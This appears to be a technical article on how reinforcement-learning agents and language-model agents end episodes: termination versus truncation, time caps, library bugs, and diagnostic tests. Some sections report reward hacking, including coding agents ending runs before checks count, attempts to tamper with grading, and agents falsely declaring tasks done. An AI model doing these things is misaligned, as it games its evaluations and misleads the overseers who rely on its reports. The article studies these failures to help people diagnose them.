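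Gymnasium's developers count a deadline built into the task as a termination, and Gymnasium offers a component that adds the current step number to what the agent sees. But Gymnasium's ordinary time limit always reports a truncation, as Towers and colleagues describe, so a designer whose task has a real deadline has to program the ending as a termination.

The Farama Foundation also treats leaving a permitted area as a truncation if the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. If leaving the room had been labeled this way, the agent in Irpan's story, which left to escape negative rewards, would in principle have gained nothing, because the algorithm would still have counted the negative rewards expected beyond the boundary. In practice, the agent never acts beyond the boundary, so the estimate of those rewards could be badly wrong.

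*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* applies the same idea to emergency stops, which its policy had learned to avoid above all else. It records them as truncations, so the episode ends but the update still uses the estimated value of the next state. Unlike with a timeout, the agent can act to avoid an emergency stop, so marking the stop as a termination changes which actions look best even when the value estimates are accurate.

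### Do current libraries get it right?

Recent work agrees that termination and truncation should be handled differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the "most consequential implementation detail". *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping through time limits as standard practice for algorithms that reuse stored steps. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for computing returns quickly on graphics processors, also distinguishes a third case, in which the program pauses mid-episode to learn. The episode has not ended, so the calculation should again include the value of what comes next.

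However, several widely used libraries have got the details wrong. The PPO code in RLlib, a library for large-scale training, marked cut-off episodes as terminated. *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* (MatthewCWeston, 2026) set out to repair this. One of the project's developers tested the fault with an environment that counts from 0 to 10 and gives a reward of 1 per step. In a complete episode, the value target at a count of 5 was 4.90, the discounted sum of the five remaining rewards. In an episode that the software cut off one step later, the target at the same count was 1.00.

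A user of the library wrote that the bug seemed to affect performance massively and that training only on complete episodes helped. The proposed fix was still open in February 2026. The developer who ran the test suspected the cause was elsewhere in the code.

Correct signals are not enough if the program has lost the state in which the episode was cut off. For speed, researchers often run thousands of copies of an environment at once, and each copy resets as soon as its episode ends, so the next state the algorithm receives is the start of a new episode. TorchRL, another library, handled this wrongly until a change by the programmer lin-erica (2025) let the algorithm use the last state before the cut-off as an approximation. Without the change, lin-erica reported, learning was much slower in the robot simulator Isaac Lab. Gymnasium dealt with the problem in version 1.0 (2024). According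 to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0*, the environment now returns the final observation in the normal way before resetting, instead of passing it along as side information.

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained walking robots in 8,192 parallel simulations to find out why Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that relies on replay, did so much worse than PPO in this setting. They name the handling of timeouts as one cause. PPO uses each step straight away and then discards it, so an estimate made at the moment of the timeout is good enough. SAC may reuse a step many times, long after the policy and its value estimates have changed. The researchers therefore store the state from just before the reset and recalculate its value at every update. With this and several other changes, SAC matched PPO on seven legged robots. The comparisons include all the changes together,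 so they don't show how much the timeout change contributed.

In *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, a bug report for the library PureJaxRL, a maintainer replied that, as he understood it, handling time limits correctly does not usually make a significant difference to performance. The constructed example suggests that both sides can be right, because the size of the effect depends on the cap and the discount factor. With a cap of 1,000 steps, the estimate is 9% too low at a discount factor of 0.99 and 3% too low at 0.97, the value Sabatini and colleagues use for SAC. With a cap of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 50% too low. Pardo and colleagues expect little harm when agents rarely reach the limit, when the discount factor is small, or when the agent can guess the time from what it sees, such as how far it has travelled.

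Libraries also disagree about the cap itself. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three versions did well overall, but differed significantly from one another in nine games. One of the three, from the Baselines library, relied on an older default that allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while the other two stopped at exactly 108,000, which is thirty minutes of play. After Hundal and colleagues set the same cap everywhere, the differences in three games were no longer significant:

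| Game | Baselines, longer cap | Baselines, 108,000 frames | The other two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlantis* | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 881,192 and 946,388 |
| *Double Dunk* | −13.4 | −3.0 | −2.7 and −3.4 |
| *Tennis* | −14.2 | −3.9 | −4.2 and −4.2 |

The longer cap raised the score in *Atlantis*, as expected in a game where a good agent never dies. In the two sports games, scores were worse with the longer cap. Hundal and colleagues attribute the differences to agents spending more time in a game before it resets, but don't explain why that lowers scores in the sports games.

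### Rewards learned from demonstrations

When the designer wrote the reward function, it is correct to count future reward as zero after a real ending, because no more reward arrives. But a reward learned from demonstrations has no fixed zero point. Adding a constant to every reward can change whether ending early is best, and the choice of reward formula in adversarial imitation learning has a similar effect.

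Suppose that the agent has copied the expert perfectly, so that the classifier can only guess and its output $D$ is 0.5 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two usual formulas give these values:

| Reward formula | Reward per step | Value of going on for ever | Value after an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | +0.69 | +69 | 0 |
| $\log D$ | −0.69 | −69 | 0 |

When the reward is $\log D$, an agent that perfectly imitates an expert who walks forever would get a higher return by falling over. The fatal step probably looks unlike the expert, so the classifier might give it a $D$ of 0.01. The agent would then receive log 0.01, or −4.6, once, instead of a return of −69 from walking on. To deter the fall, the classifier would have to put the probability that the step came from the expert below about one in $10^{30}$.

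With $-\log(1-D)$, the agent has the opposite incentive, to keep the episode going. Suppose an expert reaches a goal and stops, and the classifier gives the final step a $D$ of 0.99. An agent that copies that step receives a reward of 4.6 and the episode ends. If it lingers near the goal instead, and the classifier gives each of those steps a $D$ of only 0.05, it receives 0.051 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, those rewards add up to 5.1, so the agent gets more reward by lingering than by finishing.

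Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive formula, $-\log(1-D)$, on tasks where speed matters. People in virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot arm, either to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible or to push one block next to another. Given 600 of these demonstrations, an agent trained with the formula completely failed to learn the experts' behaviour. The same formula let Hopper stay up with no demonstrations, because longer episodes are better in Hopper. Either formula therefore builds in an assumption about the task before the agent sees any demonstration.

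Their correction is to learn a reward for the time after the ending as well. When an episode really ends, the algorithm adds an artificial "absorbing" state, marked by an extra input that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. It does the same for the expert's episodes. The classifier then learns to judge whether being finished is typical of the expert, and the agent keeps receiving the resulting reward after the end:

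$$\text{return from the last step} = r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{end}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{end}} + \gamma^3 r_{\text{end}} + \dots$$

where $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for the last real step and $r_{\text{end}}$ is the learned reward for the absorbing state.

The correction can either penalize or reward ending an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues combine it with the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is zero at $D = 0.5$. If the expert never falls and the agent often does, the absorbing state appears almost only in the agent's data. With a $D$ of 0.1 there, the agent receives −2.2 at every step after a fall, a discounted total of about −218. If the expert finishes quickly and the agent takes longer, the absorbing state is more common in the expert's data. With a $D$ of 0.6 there, finishing gives a discounted total of about +40. Once the agent matches the expert exactly, the reward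 is zero at every step, before and after the episode ends, so the agent has no reason to prefer short or long episodes.

With this correction, the agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried adding the whole sum of rewards after the ending at once, as $\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}/(1-\gamma)$. This is mathematically the same, but training was much less stable. Their algorithm adds the absorbing state only after real endings, so it still has to tell them apart from timeouts.

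### DERAIL and the *imitation* library

The paired tasks in DERAIL, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, isolate the bias because only the sign of the reward matters. Freire and colleagues set a limit of 10 steps and trained every algorithm 15 times from different random starting points. In EarlyTerm−, each step gives a reward of −1 and the quickest exit takes two steps, for a return of −2. An agent that moves at random gets about −3.9, and one that never leaves gets −10. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, never leaving scores about −3.3. Two of the three versions of GAIL scored below zero on this task because they were biased towards long episodes.

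An algorithm that learns from people's preferences did well in some runs and no better than random in others. It compared short clips of equal length and ignored that some choices ended the episode. Every step had the same true reward, so the comparisons gave the algorithm no information and it kept its initial reward function. That function was set randomly, so whether the agent stayed in the episode or ended it depended on chance.

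In response, imitation, an open-source library of such algorithms, stops with an error by default if someone tries to use adversarial imitation learning or preference learning in an environment whose episodes can end at different times. It doesn't run this check for methods that copy the expert's individual actions, because those never learn a reward for a whole episode. Users can switch the check off, but the developers don't support that setting.

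The developers also object that the way an episode ends reveals what the task is about. In a typical benchmark, someone has designed the ending by hand, so that an episode stops when a pole falls over or a car reaches the top of a hill. The developers say that an algorithm can solve two popular benchmarks by learning only whether rewards should be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues' correction removes the bias towards one sign, but in the developers' view it only lets every algorithm exploit the hint in the ending equally well. The developers recommend fixed-length episodes, which leave the agent no choice about when to end.

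An informative ending can make a poor method look good in a comparison of algorithms. It is useful to a designer who only wants a robot that works, as long as the algorithm doesn't have the opposite bias. The developers accept some informative endings as exceptions, such as ending an episode when a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube falls over, because knowing that falling is bad helps very little with solving the cube. They still want researchers to disclose the ending prominently.

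## Do language-model agents end their tasks early, and is a limit the cause?

Language-model agents often stop work long before they have to, and a limit is part of the cause for some of them. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, stops sooner and scores lower when its instructions give it less time, even if it would have finished well within the shorter limit. Other models stop at the same point whatever the limit, or stop early without one. In the tests that measured the effect, stopping early usually lowered the score or left it about the same, so most of these agents were not exploiting the scoring as the parked cars did.

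### Episodes and limits for a language-model agent

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A program called a *harness* makes the model an agent by sending it the task, carrying out each action it chooses, such as running a command, and adding the result to the session's text. One round of action and result is a *turn*. An episode starts with the instructions and terminates when the agent hands in its work or declares the task done. If a limit cuts the episode off first, it is truncated.

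Designers cap turns, tokens or hours, often several at once. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) limited agents that repair faulty programs to 10 turns and 40 minutes, and in some conditions also capped their total tokens.

The *context window* is a different kind of limit, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines as the hard limit on how many tokens a model can take in at once. The text of a session grows with every turn, so a long session eventually stops fitting. The episode can still continue if the harness replaces older text with a summary, which is called *compaction*. But a model's reasoning often gets worse well before the window is full.

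Designers also differ in how they score runs that reach a limit. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) capped box-pushing puzzles at 2,500 tokens and software repairs at 160 turns, and counted every run that exceeded its cap as a failure. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set limits of 4 to 18 hours on 26 engineering tasks and graded whatever the agent had in place when time ran out. An agent has much more reason to finish well before the limit when exceeding it means failure than when its latest version still counts.

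### Ending a run before the checks count

Coding agents in training usually earn reward when their program passes a set of automatic checks. If the checking software looks only for reported failures, an agent can earn full reward by making the run end before any check reports one. In the stopping rule, this flaw makes $K$, the reward for ending, as large as the reward for a correct solution.

The cause is the faulty check, not a time limit. The trick works equally well under a limit of a minute or a week, and it stops working once the checking software treats a missing result as a failure.

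Cole and colleagues note that developers have reported models learning to bypass unit tests (small automatic checks of code) during reinforcement learning. In 38 of 2,912 OWE-Bench runs, the model tried to raise its score without doing the intended work. No attempt to tamper with the grading succeeded, because grading runs in a separate environment with its own copy of the checks. Eight of the 38 runs still earned some credit, which the researchers removed.

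### Handing in unfinished work

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents up to 12 hours per paper to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that the work was complete or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve.

The researchers then built a variant that removed the option to finish early and prompted the model to work in small steps. The scores are percentages of a detailed grading scheme:

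| Model | Could finish early | Could not finish early |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |

o1 and o3-mini, which had tended to quit, improved a lot, and the model that had not quit got worse. Quitting may have lowered their scores, but the variant also changed the prompts, so we can't separate the two effects from the table. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Extra time alone helped o1 little. Its score rose only to 26.0 with 36 hours, and it made most of its progress in the first hour.

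More recent agents have also stopped with much of their budget left. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agent could check its remaining tokens, computing budget and time at any point. Both runs ended with more than half of the token budget unused. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program had rejected its paper again. The same work cites a note on the leaderboard of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

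Some agents stop because they wrongly conclude that they have succeeded. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, agents declared a task done in 279 episodes but had fully succeeded in only 41. When the models Gemini and Jev wrongly declared a task done, they had typically used 19% and 15% of their budgets, respectively. Three other models had used about 94 to 96%, so they were close to being cut off anyway.

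In the same test, some runs can end because the agent quits and others because the budget runs out. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own abilities into cheap products that run at scale. The budget cut off 21 of 60 runs, and the agents ended the other 39 themselves. When the researchers let agents continue past the budget, some improved substantially, but most of them still fell short. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked its task complete early, and a larger budget would not have helped in those runs.

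These early endings aren't reward hacking under the definition used for the game-playing agents. None of these tests lowered the agent's score for using time or tokens, so an agent that stopped with work still to do scored no higher than it would have by continuing. Such an agent resembles the *Breakout* model that sat idle after losing a life.

### Does the stated limit change when an agent stops?

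Cole and colleagues ran the clearest test. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same tasks and tools and changed only the time limit, including the figure stated in its instructions. They ran the aircraft task with a four-hour limit 96 times and every other Opus condition 48 times. They repeated the test on another model, GLM-5.3, with 24 runs per condition.

| Model and task | Limit (hours) | Average hours worked | Change in score (points) |
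|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, aircraft design | 4 → 8 | 1.2 → 2.5 | +14.3 |
| Opus 5.5, aircraft design | 8 → 16 | 2.5 → 8.9 | +10.8 |
| Opus 5.5, storm-surge forecasting | 4 → 8 | 2.3 → 3.4 | +7.1 |
| GLM-5.3, aircraft design | 8 → 16 | 1.6 → 1.6 | about 0 |

None of the Opus runs in the table reached its limit. On aircraft design, 38 of the 48 runs with an eight-hour limit finished within four hours, which was the shorter limit. The shorter limit lowered the score because Opus planned less work. GLM-5.3, which ignored the limit, showed no such effect.

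In the logs of the Opus runs, the model usually looks up its deadline in its first or second step. On most tasks it then works until it judges that too little time remains for another change and a full check of the result. On aircraft design, the limit of twelve test flights per agent mattered more than the deadline. Opus typically handed in its design 15 to 20 minutes after its last flight, often with hours left. It used up its flights in about 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. With sixteen hours, it spaced them about four times as far apart and kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last one.

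Cole and colleagues also ran six models on all 26 tasks with time limits from 1/128 of the normal limit to the full limit. Opus 5.5 used between 60% and 75% of the allowed time at every limit, and Claude Fable 5.2 used between 82% and 88%. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, used nearly all of the allowed time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 92% of the shortest limit but only 56% of the longest.

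An agent that works to the limit has an advantage when time is short, but using more of the time doesn't guarantee a better result. At 1/128 of the full limit, GPT-6 Astra scored 8.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.9. At the full limit, Fable scored 54.6 and Astra 44.2, although Fable left 14% of its time unused.

Stopping early can also be reasonable. The researchers took 192 finished pieces of work from two of the tasks and gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each. The average gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from zero, and on one task the extra hour made Opus's work about five points worse. The new run had no memory of the earlier one, so an hour added to the original run might have helped more.

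Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from announcing a limit. They compared five conditions on 136 short program repairs, with 544 runs in each. The capped conditions allowed 1,532 tokens in total, enough for about two attempts. One condition included an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo, since any added sentence might change how a model behaves.

| Cap enforced | Added sentence | Repairs that succeeded |
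|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | States the cap | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% |
| Yes | States the cap | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Telling the agent about the cap led to a slightly lower success rate than giving it an unrelated sentence, but the difference could be chance. Showing a countdown of the remaining tokens at every turn also made no difference.

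When the prompt stated a cap of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it, the agents used 9,281 tokens on average, about six times the cap.

The results of the two experiments are compatible, because an agent with eight hours can plan its work around the deadline, while an agent with two attempts has little to plan. The repair agents also had few ways to quit, because a run continued until the agent solved the task, hit a limit or sent three replies without code. Nabi and colleagues used small open models, mainly a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, and warn that the result may not hold for the strongest models. Cole and colleagues needed a placebo less, since both groups of agents read the same instructions with a different number.

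A larger budget doesn't help an agent that doesn't use it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested a standard search agent on hard questions with increasing tool-call budgets. The agent's accuracy stayed at 30.7% for every budget of 30 calls or more, and it hardly ever opened a web page. A second agent kept track of its budget and checked its own answers, and its accuracy rose from 29.8% with 3 calls to 37.4% with 200. The checking may explain part of that gain.

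### Agents that stop without any stated limit

If a stated limit were the only reason agents stop early, agents without one would work until the task was done. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, tested this by asking coding agents to write programs that play games. The instructions set no budget or time limit, and each agent decided when to stop.

On the simplest game, 91% of sessions ended without the agent seeing a result that showed the task was solved. The length of these sessions depended mainly on the model, from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For most models, the typical length barely changed from one game to another, but individual sessions varied two- to threefold, so it does not predict the length of any single session.

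The context window doesn't explain these stops. In most sessions, the agent stopped before the text was long enough to trigger compaction, which happened in only 38 of 330. The researchers set unannounced time limits, but information about the time appeared in 95 of the 101 sessions they examined. Only one agent reasoned about the time, and its reasoning was unrelated to stopping.

By contrast, GPT-6 Astra saw evidence of success before stopping in all 14 sessions that ended naturally, and it never stopped after a failed final test.

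These agents often had little to gain from continuing. On the simplest game, the strongest models reached 90% of their final score within the first 25–40% of a session. In harder games, working longer still led to more wins, but one agent spent about 190 hours on a *Civilization* task and delivered a program that won none of its 16 test games.

### Stopping because the context seems to be running out

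Some models rush to finish when their text suggests that they are near the end of their context window. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in the company's coding agent, Devin, where the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition nicknamed the behaviour "context anxiety".

Cognition found a workaround. It switched on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. Its usable space had not grown, so the change must have come from the larger window it appeared to have. This is good evidence that a model's estimate of its limit can cause early stopping, but Cognition published no figures.

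Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured the behaviour on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. They gave six models 270 puzzles that needed between 7 and 4,095 moves, and had a panel of language models identify answers that claimed the task was too long.

Claims of this kind appeared in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 66% of DeepSeek R1's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Among answers by the same model at the same difficulty, those that made the claim were correct 15 percentage points less often. When correct, they were 54% longer.

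Igbinedion and colleagues attribute this to models misjudging how many tokens a solution takes. Models that complained of a shortage overestimated the number by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the model had answered, so a high estimate might result from giving up rather than cause it. Among wrong answers, models also used more tokens when they complained of a shortage than when they didn't, which doesn't fit well with models quitting before they try.

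The researchers write that every puzzle was well within the models' limits of roughly 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the margin may be small for the hardest puzzles. If each move takes ten tokens to write, a solution of 4,095 moves takes about 41,000 tokens, not counting the model's reasoning.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite error. They replayed complete runs by five models and, at each step, asked the model that had produced the run how much more budget it would need. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they usually still predicted success after spending 60% of the budget.

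A rule that ended a run once the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Stopping earlier would often have been better for these agents.

### Answers that shrink during training

A token cap can give a model a direct incentive to write shorter answers if training gives no reward to answers that the cap cuts off. In a constructed example, a model that reasons briefly always finishes and is right 60% of the time, while a model that reasons at length is right 80% of the time when it finishes. If the cap cuts off 40% of the long answers, reasoning at length earns an average reward of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with 0.60 for reasoning briefly, so training favours short answers. If a higher cap cuts off only 10%, reasoning at length earns 0.72 and training favours long answers. The two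 methods earn the same average reward when the cap cuts off 25% of the long answers.

In this example the limit creates the incentive, as it did when the delivery robot chose the nearer customer. Short answers are the right choice under the cap, but they are a defect if the designer set the cap only to save computing time and wants the most accurate model.

Average recorded answer lengths can differ between caps even when the model hasn't changed, because an answer cut off at the cap is recorded at the cap's length. For example, if a model would write one answer of 2,000 tokens and another of 6,000, a cap of 4,000 tokens lowers the recorded average from 4,000 to 3,000. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore separates answers that finish from those that stop at the cap.

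To show that training under a cap makes a model briefer, researchers would have to train copies of one model under different caps and then test them all with the same generous cap. Nabi et al. and Cole et al. changed the limits only after training, so their results can't show whether training under a cap has this effect.

Igbinedion and colleagues showed that the choice of training examples affects how long a model keeps working. They trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no complaints about a shortage of tokens. The share of answers with such complaints fell from 28% to 12% on puzzles with five disks and from 63% to 34% on puzzles with seven, although the training examples included neither size. The retrained model wrote up to 38,000 tokens even when it failed. Its accuracy on five disks rose from 77% to 83%, while the accuracy of a copy trained on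 all correct solutions, including those with complaints, fell to 47%. Discarding every training answer longer than a cap might instead lead a model to stop sooner.

### Rival explanations for early stopping

Training may have rewarded agents for finishing with time to spare. Suppose an agent's work would score 0.50, and one more change would raise the score to 0.52 but might run past the time limit. If a cut-off run scores zero, the change is worth attempting only if the chance of a cut-off is below 0.02/0.52, or about 4%. An agent trained under such a rule could keep its safety margin in OWE-Bench, where it no longer needs one. Agents penalized for each token or hour would learn a similar habit. The two Claude models' use of a fixed share of their time is consistent with this explanation, but tests of finished models can't show what their developers rewarded.

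*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* suggests instead that models have a poor sense of how much an agent can do in a few hours, because they learn from human writing and agents work much faster than people. If so, an agent may stop once it has done roughly what a person could have done in the time. But the same work notes that a human researcher might have spent every remaining hour improving the paper, so simple imitation of people would predict that agents keep working. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the thirteenfold variation in typical stopping points between models in Huang and Xiao's sessions, since all of these models learned from large amounts of human text.

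A mistaken belief about the remaining budget best explains Cognition's observations. It can't explain why the research agents stopped early, since they could check their budgets at any time, or why Opus 5.5 did in OWE-Bench, since it knew its deadline. These agents may instead have misjudged what more work would achieve. Cole and colleagues asked 14 models to predict their own runs' scores on hidden test cases, and every model overestimated, by 21 points on average. In one task, Opus stopped about an hour early because it expected little further gain, though it hadn't tested its program on larger and less familiar cases.

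## How can a designer tell that an agent is ending episodes on purpose?

A designer can check by comparing the return from ending an episode with the return from continuing, before, during and after training. Here, "on purpose" means that the agent has learned to end episodes because doing so gives a higher return. It implies nothing about thoughts or intentions.

### Score trivial policies before training

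A trivial policy is a fixed rule that needs no learning, such as crashing at once or standing still. If such a rule scores higher than an unskilled attempt at the task, the objective rewards a beginner for quitting. The table gives the delivery robot's expected returns at three time limits, where $p$ is its chance of delivering.

| Policy | Cap 100 | Cap 200 | Cap 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at once | −10 | −10 | −10 |
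| Stand still until the cap | −10 | −20 | −40 |
| Honest attempt, $p$ = 0.3 | −5.5 | −12.5 | −26.5 |
| Honest attempt, $p$ = 0.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, crash after a failure, $p$ = 0.3 | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Try, crash after a failure, $p$ = 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a cap of 200, crashing immediately scores higher than the weak robot's genuine attempt at the task, and both score higher than standing still. The designer can work this out with a few lines of arithmetic before any training.

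The last two rows cover agents that quit partway. At a cap of 200, the skilled robot earns 3 by crashing whenever a delivery fails, even though comparing 2.5 with −10 makes it look safe. Similarly, a designer who tested the CARLA score only on a car that never leaves the start would see zero and miss the gain from parking after a kilometre or two.

The discount factor can reverse the ranking. At 0.99, the weak robot's honest attempt is worth about −5.4, while crashing is still worth −10. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, asks researchers to state the discount factors they use for training and evaluation. A designer should score the trivial policies under both, because the training value affects what the agent learns and the evaluation value affects which agent looks best.

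Agents can also learn to stand still to avoid losing points. Machado and colleagues report that many simpler agents do this in the Atari games *Tennis* and *Pitfall!*, where random play loses points more often than it wins them. In *Tennis*, this can mean never serving.

Benchmarks for language-model agents need the same check. In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests under a company's rules, and its score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Ignoring the customer also leaves it unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement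 Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a slightly lower retail figure of 5 out of 115 tasks, or about 4%. An agent that passes fewer than 38% of the airline tasks by trying to solve them would score higher if it ended every conversation immediately.

If a trivial policy wins, the incentive exists, but the agent may never discover that policy. If none wins, the designer has ruled out only the policies tested.

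### Crashing or staying parked in published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of test to reward functions from research on self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, and assumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car.

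They reviewed 19 papers, studied 10 of them closely and could calculate the returns for 9. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. Five of the nine appear here, with returns that Knox and colleagues estimated without discounting:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, reward mostly for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
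| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, penalty for missing a target speed | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash among pedestrians, the paper prints −515.7. Its own formula gives −2,342, and only that value fits the rest of its calculation.)

In the first three rows, the collision penalty is small compared with the reward for half a journey. This flaw differs from an incentive to quit, which depends on how much reward a car gets by crashing immediately. In the first row, a car that crashes immediately does no better than a parked one. On the roundabout, it would lose about 11 points, while a parked car loses 50 by the time limit. In the third row, it would lose roughly 50 points instead of 3,711, so a car that has not yet learned to drive does far better by crashing.

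The two reward functions that pass do so partly because their time limits are short. At the intersection, a parked car loses 0.05 points per second and the episode lasts 20 seconds. If the limit were above 202 seconds, staying parked would lose more points than crashing. Among pedestrians, the limit is two minutes, and the same reversal would happen at about 39 minutes.

Knox and colleagues also asked how much danger each reward function tolerates. They calculated the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

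$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

For the intersection, $p$ is 0.83, so driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. If the same trip had a 60-second limit, the parked car would lose 3 points, and driving would score higher even with a crash on one trip in three. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about once per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate for those drivers, before staying parked scored higher. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply.

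These returns are estimates because only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length. Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the rest and assumed typical speeds and route lengths where they had to. They also respond to the objection that a realistic collision penalty may teach an untrained agent never to drive. They say a designer can start from a competent policy, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers on self-driving cars put too little emphasis on designing the reward.

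### Log the cause of every ending during training

Once training starts, the designer should record for each episode its length, its return and the cause of its ending, such as a goal, a crash or a timeout. The warning sign is a return that rises while episodes get shorter and terminations replace timeouts. The delivery robot with a cap of 200 would produce these records:

| Behaviour | Return | Average length | Deliveries | Crashes | Timeouts |
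|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders, never delivers | −20 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Crashes at once | −10 | about 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Delivers or wanders on | 2.5 | 65 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Delivers or crashes | 3 | 50 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

A robot that goes from wandering to crashing matches the warning sign, but so does one that goes from wandering to delivering, because good deliveries are also short. A designer can tell the two apart only by the cause of the ending, which is missing from a log that lumps all terminations together. The change from the third row to the fourth is harder to spot. The delivery rate stays at 90% and the return improves, so a designer who watches only those two numbers won't notice the robot learning to crash after every failure.

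In some cases the sign never appears. A *Road Runner* agent that dies to replay Level 1 does so in the middle of an episode, so designers also have to log lost lives and restarts. Software defaults also affect what counts as an episode. According to Castro, the CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 libraries end an Atari episode by default when the agent loses a life, while Gymnasium and Dopamine do not. In a game with three lives, ending the episode at each lost life would split the same play into about three times as many episodes, each about a third as long.

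Automatic detectors can search the logs, but they make mistakes. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran detectors for six kinds of reward hacking on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. They caught 81.7% of the cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be lower if hacking were rarer. If a fifth of those episodes contained hacking, the detectors raised false alarms in about 5.6% of the clean ones. With the same detection and false alarm rates, only about one alarm in eight would be correct for an agent that hacked in 1% of its episodes. The designer should treat an alarm as a reason to watch the episode.

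### Change the cap

After training, the designer can change the time limit and see whether the agent's stopping time shifts with it. An agent that cannot observe the time needs retraining under each limit, because its fixed policy cannot respond to the change. Models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which read their deadline in the instructions, can be tested without retraining.

| When the cap gets longer | Likely cause |
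|---|---|
| The ending moves later, staying close to the cap | A deadline, as with Hopper's dive |
| Early endings become more common | A step cost, as with the delivery robot |
| Early endings become rarer | Training that counts timeouts as endings, or, if agents time out less, too little time to finish |
| Nothing changes | A restart, a score that multiplies penalties, or lack of skill |

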